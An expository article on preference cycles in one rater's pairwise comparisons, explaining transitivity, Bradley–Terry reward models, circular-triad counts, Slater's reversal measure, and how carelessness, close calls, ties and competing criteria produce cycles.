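# Preference cycles in one rater's comparisons: carelessness or competing criteria

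## What a preference cycle is and why raters' cycles matter

A preference cycle is a set of preferences that leads back to its start. Suppose a rater, a person who judges which of two items is better, compares three chatbot answers to a question about replacing an old boiler. The rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each choice looks sensible on its own, but together they leave no best answer, because every answer has lost to another.

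Cycles can appear wherever people compare options two at a time, including in psychology experiments with gambles, health surveys, and the datasets used to train chatbots. The three recorded choices alone don't show why the rater made them. Perhaps the rater had stopped reading, or found the three answers about equally good, or had a different reason for each choice and would make all three again.

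A few definitions are needed before going further. A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better. Some surveys let the rater declare a tie and others force a choice. Preferences are transitive if A over B and B over C always come with A over C. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), a review of the psychological evidence, state the condition formally, writing ≻ for "is strictly preferred to":

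$$\text{whenever } x \succ y \text{ and } y \succ z, \text{ then } x \succ z, \quad \text{for all options } x, y, z.$$

If a rater must choose one item from every pair, any failure of transitivity produces a cycle. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C, but does not pick A over C, has to pick C over A. If ties are allowed, the rater can instead call A and C equal, which breaks transitivity without producing a cycle.

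A cycle can also include more than three items. For example, a rater might prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. If the rater also prefers A to C, then A, C and D form a cycle of three. If the rater prefers C to A instead, then A, B and C do. By the same reasoning, any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, provided the rater has judged every pair without ties, so researchers usually count cycles of three, called circular triads.

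### Why no scores can reproduce a cycle

Try to give each answer a score *s*, so that the rater always prefers the answer with the higher score.

- The rater prefers A to B and B to C, so *s*(A) > *s*(B) > *s*(C), and therefore *s*(A) > *s*(C).
- The rater also prefers C to A, so *s*(C) > *s*(A), which contradicts the first line.

A finer scale doesn't help, because the order of numbers can't contain a cycle on any scale. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when there are no ties, scores that match a set of preferences exist if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, one item beats all the others, so it can take the top score. The item that beats all the remaining ones takes the next-highest score, and so on until every item has a score.

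A criterion is a quality by which a rater judges items, such as accuracy or clarity. A rater who judges by accuracy alone, and can tell exactly how accurate each answer is, will never produce a cycle, because each answer's accuracy serves as its score.

Real raters waver, so statisticians usually work with probabilities of choice. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each item one score and makes the probability of preferring it depend on the difference in scores:

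$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%.

The Bradley–Terry model allows an occasional cycle in the recorded choices, since the less likely answer sometimes wins, but it rules out a cycle in the probabilities. Under its formula, the odds along a chain multiply. If a rater picks A over B two times in three (odds of 2 to 1), and B over C two times in three, the odds of A over C must be 4 to 1, so the rater should pick A four times in five. If the rater instead picks C over A two times in three, no Bradley–Terry scores can describe those preferences. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also points out this restriction.

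If we fit the model to such a rater anyway, it can't distinguish a consistent cycle from random choices. In the boiler example, each answer has one win and one loss, so the best-fitting scores are all equal and the model predicts 50% on every pair. That prediction is right for a rater who tosses a coin without reading the answers, but the model makes the same prediction for a rater who would repeat the cycle every time.

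Raters' cycles matter for AI because reward models learn from raters' comparisons to score AI outputs, and those scores guide the training of other models. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three stages. Developers first train a language model on good demonstrations. They then train a reward model on people's pairwise comparisons. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the first-stage model.

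The middle stage introduces the single scale. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each record in the dataset usually consists of a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response, and the most common training objective is the Bradley–Terry model. The reward model typically ends in a component that outputs one number for each response, and training pushes the preferred response's number above the other's. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude that a model that gives each response one score enforces transitivity, whether or not the raters' choices were transitive.

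Replacing the Bradley–Terry formula with a different curve wouldn't fix this. Liu and colleagues' impossibility result requires only that the preferred response get the higher score, and assumes nothing about how the size of the gap relates to the probability of choice. To represent cycles, developers have to use something other than a single score per response, and some newer methods do.

### One rater's cycle and a majority's cycle

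Much of the writing on cycles in AI preference data is about groups of raters. A group can produce a cycle even when none of its members does, as the French mathematician Condorcet described in 1785. The smallest case needs three raters and three items.

| Rater | Order, best first | x or y? | y or z? | z or x? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z | x | y | x |
| 2 | y, z, x | y | y | z |
| 3 | z, x, y | x | z | z |
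| Majority | none | x | y | z |

Each of the three raters here is transitive, but two prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x.

In Condorcet's own example, which Barnett translates in *The French Connection* (2020), 60 voters choose among three candidates. They favour A over B by 33 to 27, B over C by 42 to 18, and C over A by 35 to 25. Condorcet called such an outcome a contradictory system, and noted that two of the eight possible outcomes for three candidates are contradictory.

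Liu and colleagues simulated how often a group of transitive raters produces a majority cycle. They divided a population among the six possible orders of three responses in different ways, and about 6% of the divisions gave a cycle. If at least three raters each pick an order at random, the probability of at least one majority cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Real raters don't pick at random, but Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for a model in which some responses are more popular than others.

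We can't infer anything about an individual rater from this. Liu and colleagues assume that each rater has a strict ranking, which rules out cycles. They reason that cyclic preferences would make it impossible to align a model even with one person. Condorcet also ruled out individual cycles, by having voters submit rankings, and held that a self-contradictory vote would have to be discounted.

If one rater compared A with B, a second compared B with C, and a third compared C with A, a cycle in the pooled data may only reflect their different tastes. *Extracting preference relations from data* (2025) treats this as one of the two central problems in testing transitivity, along with how to model differences between people. A cycle is evidence about a particular rater only if that rater made all three comparisons.

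### Four explanations for one rater's cycle

In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, the psychologist Birnbaum (2021) lists four possible explanations for an apparent violation of transitivity: random error, changing preferences, differences between individuals, and truly intransitive behaviour. Differences between individuals can't explain a cycle in one rater's comparisons. There are still four explanations to consider, because random error covers two separate situations, one that reflects on the rater and one that reflects mostly on the items.

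1. The rater is not paying attention, and so records choices that differ from the rater's actual preferences.
2. The items are so close in quality, for this rater, that a forced choice is not far from a coin flip.
3. The rater weighs several criteria, and different criteria settle different pairs, for example under a rule that brings in a second criterion only when the first shows little difference.
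4. The rater's preferences change during the work, so that the three choices come from different orders, each of them transitive.

The fourth is Condorcet's paradox within a single person. Birnbaum gives the example of someone who ranks three options in the order xyz a third of the time, yzx a third of the time and zxy the rest. That person will prefer x to y two-thirds of the time, and likewise y to z and z to x, without ever holding a cyclic preference.

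The cycle exists in the rater's preferences at a single moment only under the third explanation. Under the others, it exists only in the recorded choices, which a single mistake can change. Suppose a rater's true order is A, B, C, and the rater presses the wrong button once. A slip on A against C produces a cycle, while a slip on A against B produces the order B, A, C, which is consistent but wrong. If a rater's preferences do form a cycle, a slip on any one of the three pairs produces a consistent ranking. Three choices are therefore weak evidence of whether a rater's preferences form a cycle.

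Writers on AI training tend to give the third explanation. Raheja and Pochhi, for instance, state that cycles occur "when different attributes dominate different comparisons", without discussing it further. Psychologists have argued about this explanation for decades. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered the data from more than 20 studies of supposedly intransitive people and animals, and found most of what they could analyse consistent with transitive preferences that vary over time. They want evidence "beyond a reasonable doubt" before anyone claims that preferences are intransitive. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* (2023) summarises later experiments by Butler and Pogrebna, who concluded instead that the cycles they observed were real preferences and not noise.

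Birnbaum then used Butler and Pogrebna's design, giving each of 22 people every choice 60 times. Most people's choices were consistent with transitivity. Seven people showed significant evidence of truly cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their preferences had changed during the study. The choices were between gambles, so the proportions may not carry over to people reading chatbot answers. But the results make it unlikely that one explanation covers everybody.

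The right way to handle a rater's data depends on which explanation is correct. If the rater was careless, the choices carry little information, and a developer may reasonably discard them. If the answers were nearly equal, the rater did nothing wrong, and the survey should probably have offered a tie. If the rater's preferences were changing, each choice was sound when the rater made it, and it is a mistake to treat them all as reports of one fixed ranking.

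When raters weigh several criteria, discarding cyclic answers can defeat the purpose of collecting the data. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* reports an experiment in which 98 economics students at the University of Kiel chose between medical prospects. Each prospect combined a risk of immediate death, a number of extra years of life for those who survive, and a number of days with migraine per week. The experimenters set the values so that anyone who picks whichever prospect is better on most of the three attributes will produce a cycle. Such a student has read every number and applied a rule. Surveys of this kind are meant to measure how people trade length of life against pain and risk, and removing everyone with a cycle would discard that student's answer.

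Even so, researchers do propose cycles as a sign of quality. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) recommends reporting an "intransitivity ratio" alongside any ranking built from pairwise choices, while granting that cycles can come from mixed motivations or from values that deliberately form a loop. The ratio is meant to grade the ranking, because a ranking is a poor summary of someone who chooses in cycles, whatever the cause. Cycles alone don't show that the rater did poor work, and a rater can do poor work without producing any. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A rater who always picks the more confident answer, and never checks a fact, could make thousands of comparisons without a cycle.

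## Counting the cycles in one rater's comparisons

A rater who compares every pair among six items makes 15 choices. Those choices contain 20 triples, any of which may be a cycle. One cycle is weak evidence about a rater, but a count over all 20 triples may be better. Checking triples one at a time soon becomes tedious, since 100 items contain 161,700 of them. *On the Method of Paired Comparisons*, by Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith (1940), gives a shortcut that counts the cycles using only the number of comparisons each item won. *Can LLMs Rank?*, by Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), applies it to language models that rank homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment.

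The method assumes that one rater has judged every pair once, with no ties.

### From wins to circular triads

Comparing three items in pairs produces three wins. In a transitive triple, exactly one item beats both of the others, so the wins split 2, 1, 0. In a circular triad, each item wins once, so no item beats both of the others.

This lets us count the transitive triples by their top items. Suppose item *i* won $a_i$ comparisons. Take any two of the items it beat. Together with item *i* they form a transitive triple with *i* on top, whichever of the two beat the other. The number of ways to pick two items from $a_i$ is $\binom{a_i}{2} = a_i(a_i-1)/2$. Adding this up over all *n* items gives every transitive triple once, and the remaining triples must be circular. The number of circular triads is

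$$d = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \binom{a_i}{2}, \qquad \text{where } \binom{n}{3} = \frac{n(n-1)(n-2)}{6}.$$

In Kendall and Babington Smith's example, the rater is a dog that chose between six foods, two at a time. The documentation of a statistics package from the University of Tübingen reproduces the dog's choices.

| Food | Chosen over | Wins | Triples it tops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meat | biscuit, chocolate, pear, cheese | 4 | 6 |
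| Chocolate | biscuit, apple, pear, cheese | 4 | 6 |
| Biscuit | apple, pear | 2 | 1 |
| Pear | apple, cheese | 2 | 1 |
| Cheese | biscuit, apple | 2 | 1 |
| Apple | meat | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 15 |

Of the 20 triples, 15 are transitive, so 5 are circular. Four of these involve the dog's odd choice of apple over meat. For instance, the dog took meat over biscuit and biscuit over apple, but apple over meat. The same happens with chocolate, pear or cheese in place of biscuit. In the fifth cycle, the dog took biscuit over pear, pear over cheese, and cheese over biscuit.

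### The coefficient of consistence

Kendall and Babington Smith divided the count of cycles by the largest count possible for that number of items, because five cycles among six items is a very different result from five among sixty.

To find the largest number, look for the wins that make the sum in the formula smallest. The total number of wins is fixed, at one per comparison. Moving one win from an item with *p* wins to an item with *q* wins takes *p* − 1 off the sum and adds *q* to it. That lowers the sum whenever *p* is at least *q* + 2, so the sum is smallest when the wins are as even as possible. Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, gives a proof along these lines. With an odd number of items, every item can win exactly half of its comparisons. With an even number, half of the items win *n*/2 and the other half win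 one fewer. Putting these wins into the formula gives

$$d_{\max} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{n^3 - n}{24} & \text{if } n \text{ is odd,} \\[2ex] \dfrac{n^3 - 4n}{24} & \text{if } n \text{ is even.} \end{cases}$$

Some sets of choices reach the maximum. For odd *n*, this happens when the items can be arranged in a circle so that each one beats the (*n* − 1)/2 items that follow it.

The coefficient of consistence, which many authors call the coefficient of consistency, is then

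$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{d}{d_{\max}}.$$

It equals 1 when the choices contain no cycles and 0 when they contain as many as possible. For six items the maximum is (216 − 24)/24 = 8, so the dog, with 5 cycles, scores 1 − 5/8 = 0.375.

### Comparing the count with coin flips

To judge whether a value like 0.375 is good or bad, Kendall and Babington Smith compared the number of cycles with the number a rater would produce by flipping a fair coin for every pair.

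Three coin flips have eight equally likely outcomes, and two of them are circular, one in each direction. Each triple is therefore a cycle with probability 1/4, and the expected number of cycles is a quarter of the number of triples:

$$E(d) = \frac{1}{4}\binom{n}{3}.$$

The variance takes one more step, because triples overlap. A single triple contributes either 1 or 0 to the count, with a variance of 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. Two different triples can share at most one pair. Whichever way the coin falls on that shared pair, each triple still needs its two other coins to fall in one particular way to become a cycle, so its probability stays at 1/4. Those other coins are different for the two triples, so learning that one triple is a cycle gives no information about the other. The variances simply add up:

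$$\operatorname{Var}(d) = \frac{3}{16}\binom{n}{3}.$$

For six items, this gives a mean of 5 cycles and a variance of 3.75. The dog produced 5 cycles, the average for choices made by coin flips.

The significance test is the probability that a coin-flipper would produce as few cycles as the rater did, or fewer. If it is small, we can reject the idea that the rater chose at random. With many items, the normal curve gives a good approximation, as the statistician Moran later proved. With few items it doesn't, and it's better to list every possibility. Six items allow 2^15 = 32,768 different sets of choices:

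| Circular triads | Sets of choices | Chance of this many or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 960 | 5.1% |
| 2 | 2,240 | 12.0% |
| 3 | 2,880 | 20.8% |
| 4 | 6,240 | 39.8% |
| 5 | 3,648 | 50.9% |
| 6 | 8,640 | 77.3% |
| 7 | 4,800 | 91.9% |
| 8 | 2,640 | 100% |

The dog's result has a probability of 51%, so the test gives no reason to think that it did anything but choose at random.

The table also shows why the normal curve fails here. The frequencies go up and down, with 5 cycles much rarer than 4 or 6, and the number of cycles can't exceed 8, only three above the mean. For one cycle or fewer, the normal approximation gives about 3.5%, even with the usual correction for whole numbers. The true figure is 5.1%, which is above the conventional 5% threshold.

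Kendall also offered a chi-square approximation, which is more accurate than the normal curve. According to the Tübingen documentation, it may be incorrect with fewer than eight items. The package uses exact tables for small sets. It can instead simulate raters who choose at random, 2,000 by default, and count how many are at least as consistent as the real rater.

With very few items, no result can pass the test. Five items have 1,024 possible sets of choices, of which 120 contain no cycle, so a coin-flipper produces a perfect record 11.7% of the time. Iida, in *Ordinality Consistency Test about Items and Notation of a Pairwise Comparison Matrix*, lists the largest counts that pass at the 5% level, based on exact distributions:

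| Items | Triples | Maximum | Coin-flip mean | Largest count that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | none |
| 6 | 20 | 8 | 5 | 1 (at 5.1%) |
| 7 | 35 | 14 | 8.75 | 3 |
| 8 | 56 | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| 9 | 84 | 30 | 21 | 13 |

The test is easy to pass: as the last row shows, a rater with nine items can produce 13 cycles and still do so. Passing is evidence that the rater was not choosing purely at random, which we hope is true of almost anyone who read the items. Chatterjee and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments*, call the coin-flip model often unrealistic because it makes every item equally likely to beat every other, while real items usually differ in quality. They work out how the count varies under much more general models, and use this to put a confidence interval around the coefficient instead of only testing it against chance.

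*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) starts from the opposite assumption, that the comparisons come from a single scale, and treats cyclical preferences as evidence against it. Its tests are for comparisons that also record by how much one item beat the other. A rater can easily pass the coin-flip test and still fail a test of this kind, if their comparisons contain fewer cycles than coin flips would produce but more than a single scale would explain.

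Failing the coin-flip test is also ambiguous. According to Iida, sensory testers, who have people compare samples by taste or smell, assume that the samples have a true order and use the test to check whether the person can judge them. Iida uses the test in the analytic hierarchy process, a method for making decisions through pairwise comparisons, and instead assumes that the person is capable and checks whether the items can be ranked at all. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the count can't be used to tell which assumption is right. Kendall and Babington Smith thought that the items might be too close for the judge to tell apart, that the quality being judged might not lie on a single scale, or that several causes might be at work together.

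Chatterjee and Bhattacharya give an example of this ambiguity. A rater compares items from a large set divided into three equal groups called rock, paper and scissors. The rater always picks rock over scissors, scissors over paper and paper over rock, and flips a coin between two items from the same group. A random triple has one item from each group with probability 2/9, and is then always a cycle. All three items come from one group with probability 1/9, and they then form a cycle a quarter of the time. Otherwise, two items come from the same group and the third beats both or loses to both, so there is no cycle. The total is 2/9 + 1/36 = 1/4, the same share as for a rater who flips a coin every time, even though most of the rock-paper-scissors rater's choices follow a fixed rule.

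The coefficient of consistence needs similar care, because its zero point is the maximum number of cycles and not the number expected by chance. Pokharel and colleagues rewrite it in terms of *r*, the share of triples that are circular. (One minus this share is the transitivity satisfaction rate, which some projects use to screen raters.)

$$\zeta = 1 - 4r \cdot \frac{n-2}{n+1} \ \text{ for odd } n, \qquad \zeta = 1 - 4r \cdot \frac{n-1}{n+2} \ \text{ for even } n.$$

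Setting *r* to 1/4 gives the average coefficient for a rater who flips a coin, which is 0.5 with five items, 0.375 with six, 0.14 with twenty and 0.03 with a hundred. A coefficient of 0.4 is therefore worse than chance with five items and far better than chance with a hundred, so comparing the coefficients of two raters who judged different numbers of items makes little sense.

### One reversed choice can produce 1 cycle or 100

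Even with the number of items fixed, the count is a poor measure of how far a rater is from having a consistent order. Regenwetter and colleagues show this with two imaginary sets of preferences, each over 102 shapes numbered 0 to 101. In both sets, the person prefers the higher-numbered shape in every pair but one. The shapes in the first set are octagons, and the exception is that octagon 0 beats octagon 2. The shapes in the second set are triangles, and the exception is that triangle 0 beats triangle 101.

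Each set is one reversed choice away from a perfect order. The octagons contain one cycle: 2 beats 1, 1 beats 0, and 0 beats 2. The triangles contain 100 cycles, because each triangle from 1 to 100 loses to 101 and beats 0, and 0 beats 101.

If a rater's choices follow an order except for one reversed pair, the number of cycles equals the number of items ranked between the two. Reversing two neighbours creates no cycle, because the choices still follow an order with those two items swapped.

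With 102 items, the coefficient of consistence barely shows the difference, since the maximum is 44,200 cycles and both sets of preferences score above 0.99. With small sets, a single choice can change the coefficient substantially. Suppose a rater agrees with a perfect order of six items on 14 of the 15 pairs. If the remaining choice puts the third item above the first, the rater has one cycle and a coefficient of 0.875. If it puts the last item above the first, the rater has four cycles and a coefficient of 0.5. Someone choosing at random would score 0.5 or higher about 40% of the time, so the test can't distinguish this rater from a random one.

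There is some reason to count the second choice more heavily, because picking the worst of six items over the best is stranger than confusing two middling ones and may be a better sign that something went wrong. But the count weights that choice by the number of items ranked between the two, which depends on which items the researcher included. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a count of zero indicates transitivity, but they doubt that a positive count shows how close a rater is to it.

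### Slater's measure: the fewest reversals

In 1961 Patrick Slater proposed counting choices instead of cycles. His measure, *i*, is the smallest number of choices that must be reversed to produce a consistent order (Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker, 1995, *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*). The orders reachable with that many reversals are called nearest adjoining orders.

On this measure, the octagons and the triangles both score 1. The six-item rater who puts the last item above the first also scores 1, as does the one with a single cycle.

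The dog scores 2. Reversing its choice of apple over meat removes four of its five cycles. The fifth, of biscuit, pear and cheese, doesn't contain that pair, so it needs its own reversal, and reversing any of its three choices will do. The dog therefore has three nearest adjoining orders, which all start with meat and chocolate and end with apple but differ in how they arrange the middle three foods. These orders seem to describe the dog more fairly than "no better than chance" does. Thirteen of its 15 choices fit a single order, although with so few items that isn't strong evidence of a real order of preference.

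If the dog has a fixed order of preference, Slater's *i* is also the minimum number of mistakes it made. At least two of its choices were wrong, and more may have been, because some mistakes change the order without creating a cycle. If the dog has no fixed order, the reversed choices need not be mistakes.

Slater's measure has drawbacks too:

- It is hard to compute. The count of cycles needs only the wins, but finding the fewest reversals means searching among orders, and six items already have 720. Maas and colleagues quote a 1988 textbook that calls the calculation "a formidable challenge" unless the number of objects is small. Computers have improved since then, but no known method is fast for every large set.
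- It treats all choices as equally important. Maas and colleagues give the example of someone judging the seriousness of crimes, who will have no difficulty choosing between murder and driving through a red light. A reversal on that pair would count the same as a reversal on two similar thefts. Their own method has the rater judge each pair several times, and never reverses a choice that came out the same way every time.

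### Ties and missing pairs

Both measures are simplest when the rater picks a winner in every pair. If the rater can declare a tie, a triple can be inconsistent without being a cycle. Kułakowski adds two kinds of inconsistent triple. In one, the rater calls A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefers A to C. In the other, the rater calls A and B equal, but prefers A to C and C to B.

Allowing ties changes the maximum number of inconsistent triples. Four items can have at most two circular triads without ties, but all four triples can be inconsistent if ties are allowed. This happens, for example, when A beats B, C beats D, and every other pair is tied. Kułakowski concludes that the 1940 formulas no longer apply and derives a new index.

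It's debatable whether two ties and a preference should count as inconsistent. They should if "equal" means exactly equal in value. But raters often say "equal" when they can't see a difference, and someone who can't tell A from B, or B from C, may still be able to tell A from C because the two small differences add up. Counting that triple as inconsistent would penalise the rater for answering honestly.

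Ties also leave the coin-flip test without an obvious benchmark, because a coin flip can't produce a tie. Iida shows how arbitrary it is to choose a probability for ties. In the analytic hierarchy process, people answer on a numerical scale in which 1 means equal. Picking at random from one common version of the scale gives a tie 1 time in 17, or 1 time in 9 if the scale uses only odd numbers. Treating win, lose and tie as equally likely gives a tie 1 time in 3. Iida's solution is to remove as many ties as possible before testing, by merging tied items that compare in the same way with everything else and asking the person to reconsider the rest. Researchers can also forbid ties from the start, but then a rater who sees no difference has to guess, which creates cycles.

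Missing pairs cause a different problem, because the formula uses each item's number of wins, and that count is incomplete when some pairs were never compared. Biologists who study dominance among animals often face this, because some pairs never fight. One suggestion was to give each animal half a win for every unknown pair. *An improved test of linearity in dominance hierarchies* (de Vries, 1995) shows that this makes the index systematically too low and can throw the significance level off by up to about a factor of two in either direction.

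An example with three items shows why the index comes out low. Suppose A beat B and B beat C, but nobody compared A with C. The true number of cycles is either 0 or 1, depending on the missing result, and deciding that result by coin flip would give an average of 1/2. If A and C each get half a win instead, the items score 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the formula gives 3/4. Splitting the win makes the totals more even, which raises the number of cycles the formula gives. Each missing pair scored this way adds a quarter of a cycle compared with flipping a coin.

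Pokharel and colleagues avoid the problem by counting cycles only among triples where the rater judged all three pairs. If the researcher picks the pairs at random, the share of cycles in those triples is an unbiased estimate of the share in the full set. If a project instead sends raters mostly pairs that look close in quality, the complete triples will be unusually hard, and their share of cycles will probably be higher than the same rater's share on the full set. Even with random pairs, few triples are complete. If each pair has a probability *p* of being included, a triple is complete with probability *p*³. With 100 items and a fifth of the pairs, that still leaves about 1,300 triples, but with six items and half the pairs, it leaves two or three.

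## Cycles from inattention and from close calls

Inattention and close calls can both make a recorded choice differ from the rater's actual preference. The probability of such a difference is the pair's error rate. Carelessness is a high error rate caused by inattention rather than by the difficulty of the pair. A close call is a pair whose items the rater finds equal or nearly equal, even after trying hard to tell them apart.

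People occasionally make errors even when they are paying attention. Birnbaum lists misreading the problem, misremembering information, failing to combine it properly and pressing the wrong button. He also distinguishes "trembling hand" errors, which are equally likely on every pair, from "trembling brain" errors, which are more likely on some pairs than on others. The trembling hand is the simpler case and a reasonable first model of a rater whose attention lapses at random.

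### The same error rate on every pair

Suppose a rater's true order is A, B, C, and the rater records the wrong choice with probability *e* on each pair, independently. The rater can produce a cycle in two ways:

- A over B, B over C, C over A. Only the choice between A and C is wrong, which has probability (1 − *e*)²*e*.
- B over A, C over B, A over C. The choice between A and C is right and the other two are wrong, which has probability *e*²(1 − *e*).

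The other six combinations of choices all give a consistent order, so the probability of a cycle is

$$(1-e)^2 e + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)\,[(1-e) + e] = e(1-e).$$

The chance that a triple forms a cycle is 9% at *e* = 0.1, 16% at *e* = 0.2, and 25% at *e* = 0.5, the same as for coin flips. With six items and an error rate of 10%, we should expect 1.8 cycles among the 20 triples.

At *e* = 0.1 the rater gets at least one of the three choices wrong 27% of the time, but only a third of those cases contain a cycle. The formula gives the same result for *e* and 1 − *e*, so a rater who misread the instructions and picks the worse answer 90% of the time also produces cycles in 9% of triples, while one who always picks the worse answer produces none.

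Careless raters needn't make independent errors, either. One might press the left-hand button every time without reading the items. If the survey places the items left or right at random, this amounts to flipping coins, and a quarter of the triples will be cycles. But if the survey always puts the earlier item in its list on the left, the rater will choose A over B, B over C and A over C, which contains no cycle.

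### When some pairs are harder than others

An attentive rater is unlikely to have the same error rate on every pair of answers. Confusing the best answer with the worst should be rarer than confusing two answers next to each other in the ranking, as it is in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose three items are spaced one unit apart in score. The rater picks the worse of two neighbouring items 27% of the time, and picks the worst item over the best, which are two units apart, 12% of the time. One cycle needs a single mistake, on the widest pair, and has probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6.4%. The opposite cycle needs mistakes on both narrower pairs and has probability 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.88, also about 6.4%. The total probability of a cycle is about 13%.

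| Gap between neighbours | Errors on neighbours | Errors on best against worst | Triples that are cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 27% | 21% |
| 1 | 27% | 12% | 13% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A rater whose habits don't change can therefore produce cycles in a fifth of the triples from one set of items and in almost none from another.

A careless rater who gets 15% of all pairs wrong, however far apart the items are, produces cycles in about 13% of triples (0.15 × 0.85). That is about the same as the attentive rater's rate on items one unit apart, but almost thirty times the attentive rater's rate on items three units apart, so easier items are needed to distinguish the two raters by their cycles.

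### Why the direction of a cycle proves little

The two cycles in the Bradley–Terry example had the same probability, and this is true for any three scores. Write $w_A = e^{s_A}$, where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms, and likewise for B and C. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes $P(A \succ B) = w_A/(w_A + w_B)$, and the probability of the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is

$$\frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B}\cdot\frac{w_B}{w_B+w_C}\cdot\frac{w_C}{w_C+w_A} = \frac{w_A w_B w_C}{(w_A+w_B)(w_B+w_C)(w_C+w_A)}.$$

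Reversing all three choices makes the numerators $w_B$, $w_C$ and $w_A$, which leaves the product unchanged. If Bradley–Terry describes a rater's errors, cycles should be equally common in both directions.

A theory of how people choose may predict cycles in one particular direction. Birnbaum describes how researchers have used this prediction as a test, arguing that the predicted cycles reflect real preferences if they are much more common than the opposite ones.

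It fails because the symmetry between the two cycle directions depends on how errors vary between pairs. If every pair has the same error rate *e*, a cycle in one direction takes one mistake and a cycle in the other takes two, so the first is more common by a factor of (1 − *e*)/*e*. At *e* = 0.1, a rater whose true preferences never form a cycle produces the first in 8.1% of triples and the second in 0.9%. Under Bradley–Terry, the single mistake has to fall on the easiest pair, where mistakes are least likely, and this exactly offsets needing only one.

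Small departures from Bradley–Terry are enough to make one direction of cycle more common than the other. In an older model, proposed by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927, perceived values follow a normal distribution. If we space the items so that the rater picks the better neighbour 84% of the time (one standard deviation), the cycle that needs two mistakes is more common than the one that needs only one, occurring in 2.5% of triples compared with 1.6%.

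Birnbaum gives a more extreme case, for a different purpose, in which a person has the fixed order X, Y, Z but errs on 10% of choices between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z, and 30% between X and Z. This person chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or 24.3%, and the reverse cycle with probability 0.7%. The total is 25%, the same as if every choice were a coin flip, but 97% of the cycles run in the same direction. Someone who looked only at the cycles would probably conclude that the person's preferences were strongly and systematically intransitive.

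Birnbaum credits the point about asymmetry to *Intransitive cycles* (Sopher and Gigliotti, 1993), which tested whether observed cycles were choices or errors. Sopher and Gigliotti used data from their first experiment to estimate error probabilities and the share of people holding each pattern of preferences. A model that allowed some people to have truly cyclic preferences did no better than one that allowed only transitive ones. Their second experiment also supported the conclusion that the cycles came from random error. These results may not hold for other people and other items, and Birnbaum's own experiment found some people with cycles that error couldn't explain. He identified them by repeating each comparison to estimate the error rates, rather than by counting which way the cycles ran.

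Equal numbers of cycles in both directions don't rule out real cyclic preferences, because a person could hold one cyclic preference at some times and its opposite at others.

### How a forced choice turns indifference into cycles

If a rater finds three items exactly equal but must pick a winner in each pair, the picks are random, and on average a quarter of such triples will be cycles. If only two of the items are equal and the rater reliably recognises the third as better or worse, there will be no cycles, because either guess between the equal pair is consistent with the other two choices.

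In a stranger case, the rater makes no mistakes and is perfectly sure about one of the pairs. Birnbaum describes a person who is indifferent between a trip to Paris and a trip to Rome. The person will always choose the Rome trip plus $1 over the Rome trip alone. But a dollar isn't enough to decide between the two cities, so the person is still equally likely to choose Paris or Rome plus $1.

If this person has to choose on all three pairs, the coin flips will put Paris above Rome-plus-a-dollar and plain Rome above Paris a quarter of the time, creating a cycle. The opposite cycle never occurs, because it would require turning down a free dollar. So indifference alone can produce cycles as often as random clicking does, but the cycles from indifference all run in the same direction.

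Two trips to Rome that differ by a dollar are very close in value but very easy to compare. Birnbaum uses this example to show that the probability of a choice can't depend only on the difference in value. The example also shows that whether a comparison is a close call depends on both the pair and the rater.

If the survey allows ties, the same person will call Paris equal to both Rome trips but still prefer one Rome trip to the other, so the answers no longer form a cycle. There is some evidence of how often this pattern occurs.

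Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, asked online workers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search query. They took 12 queries from TREC, a programme for testing search engines, whose trained assessors had already graded the pages. For each query they chose 12 pages, four from each of three grades, and collected two sets of judgements on all 66 pairs. Workers had to choose one page in the first set, but could also call the pages equivalent in the second.

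| Type of triple | Share that was transitive |
|---|---|
| Forced choice, all triples | 96% |
| Tie allowed, no ties in the triple | 98% |
| Tie allowed, one tie | 90% |
| Tie allowed, two or three ties | 32% |
| Tie allowed, all triples | 75% |

The 32% means that when A was judged equal to B and B equal to C, A was usually not judged equal to C. Each of these failures consists of two ties and a preference, the same pattern as Paris and the two Rome trips, and none is a cycle.

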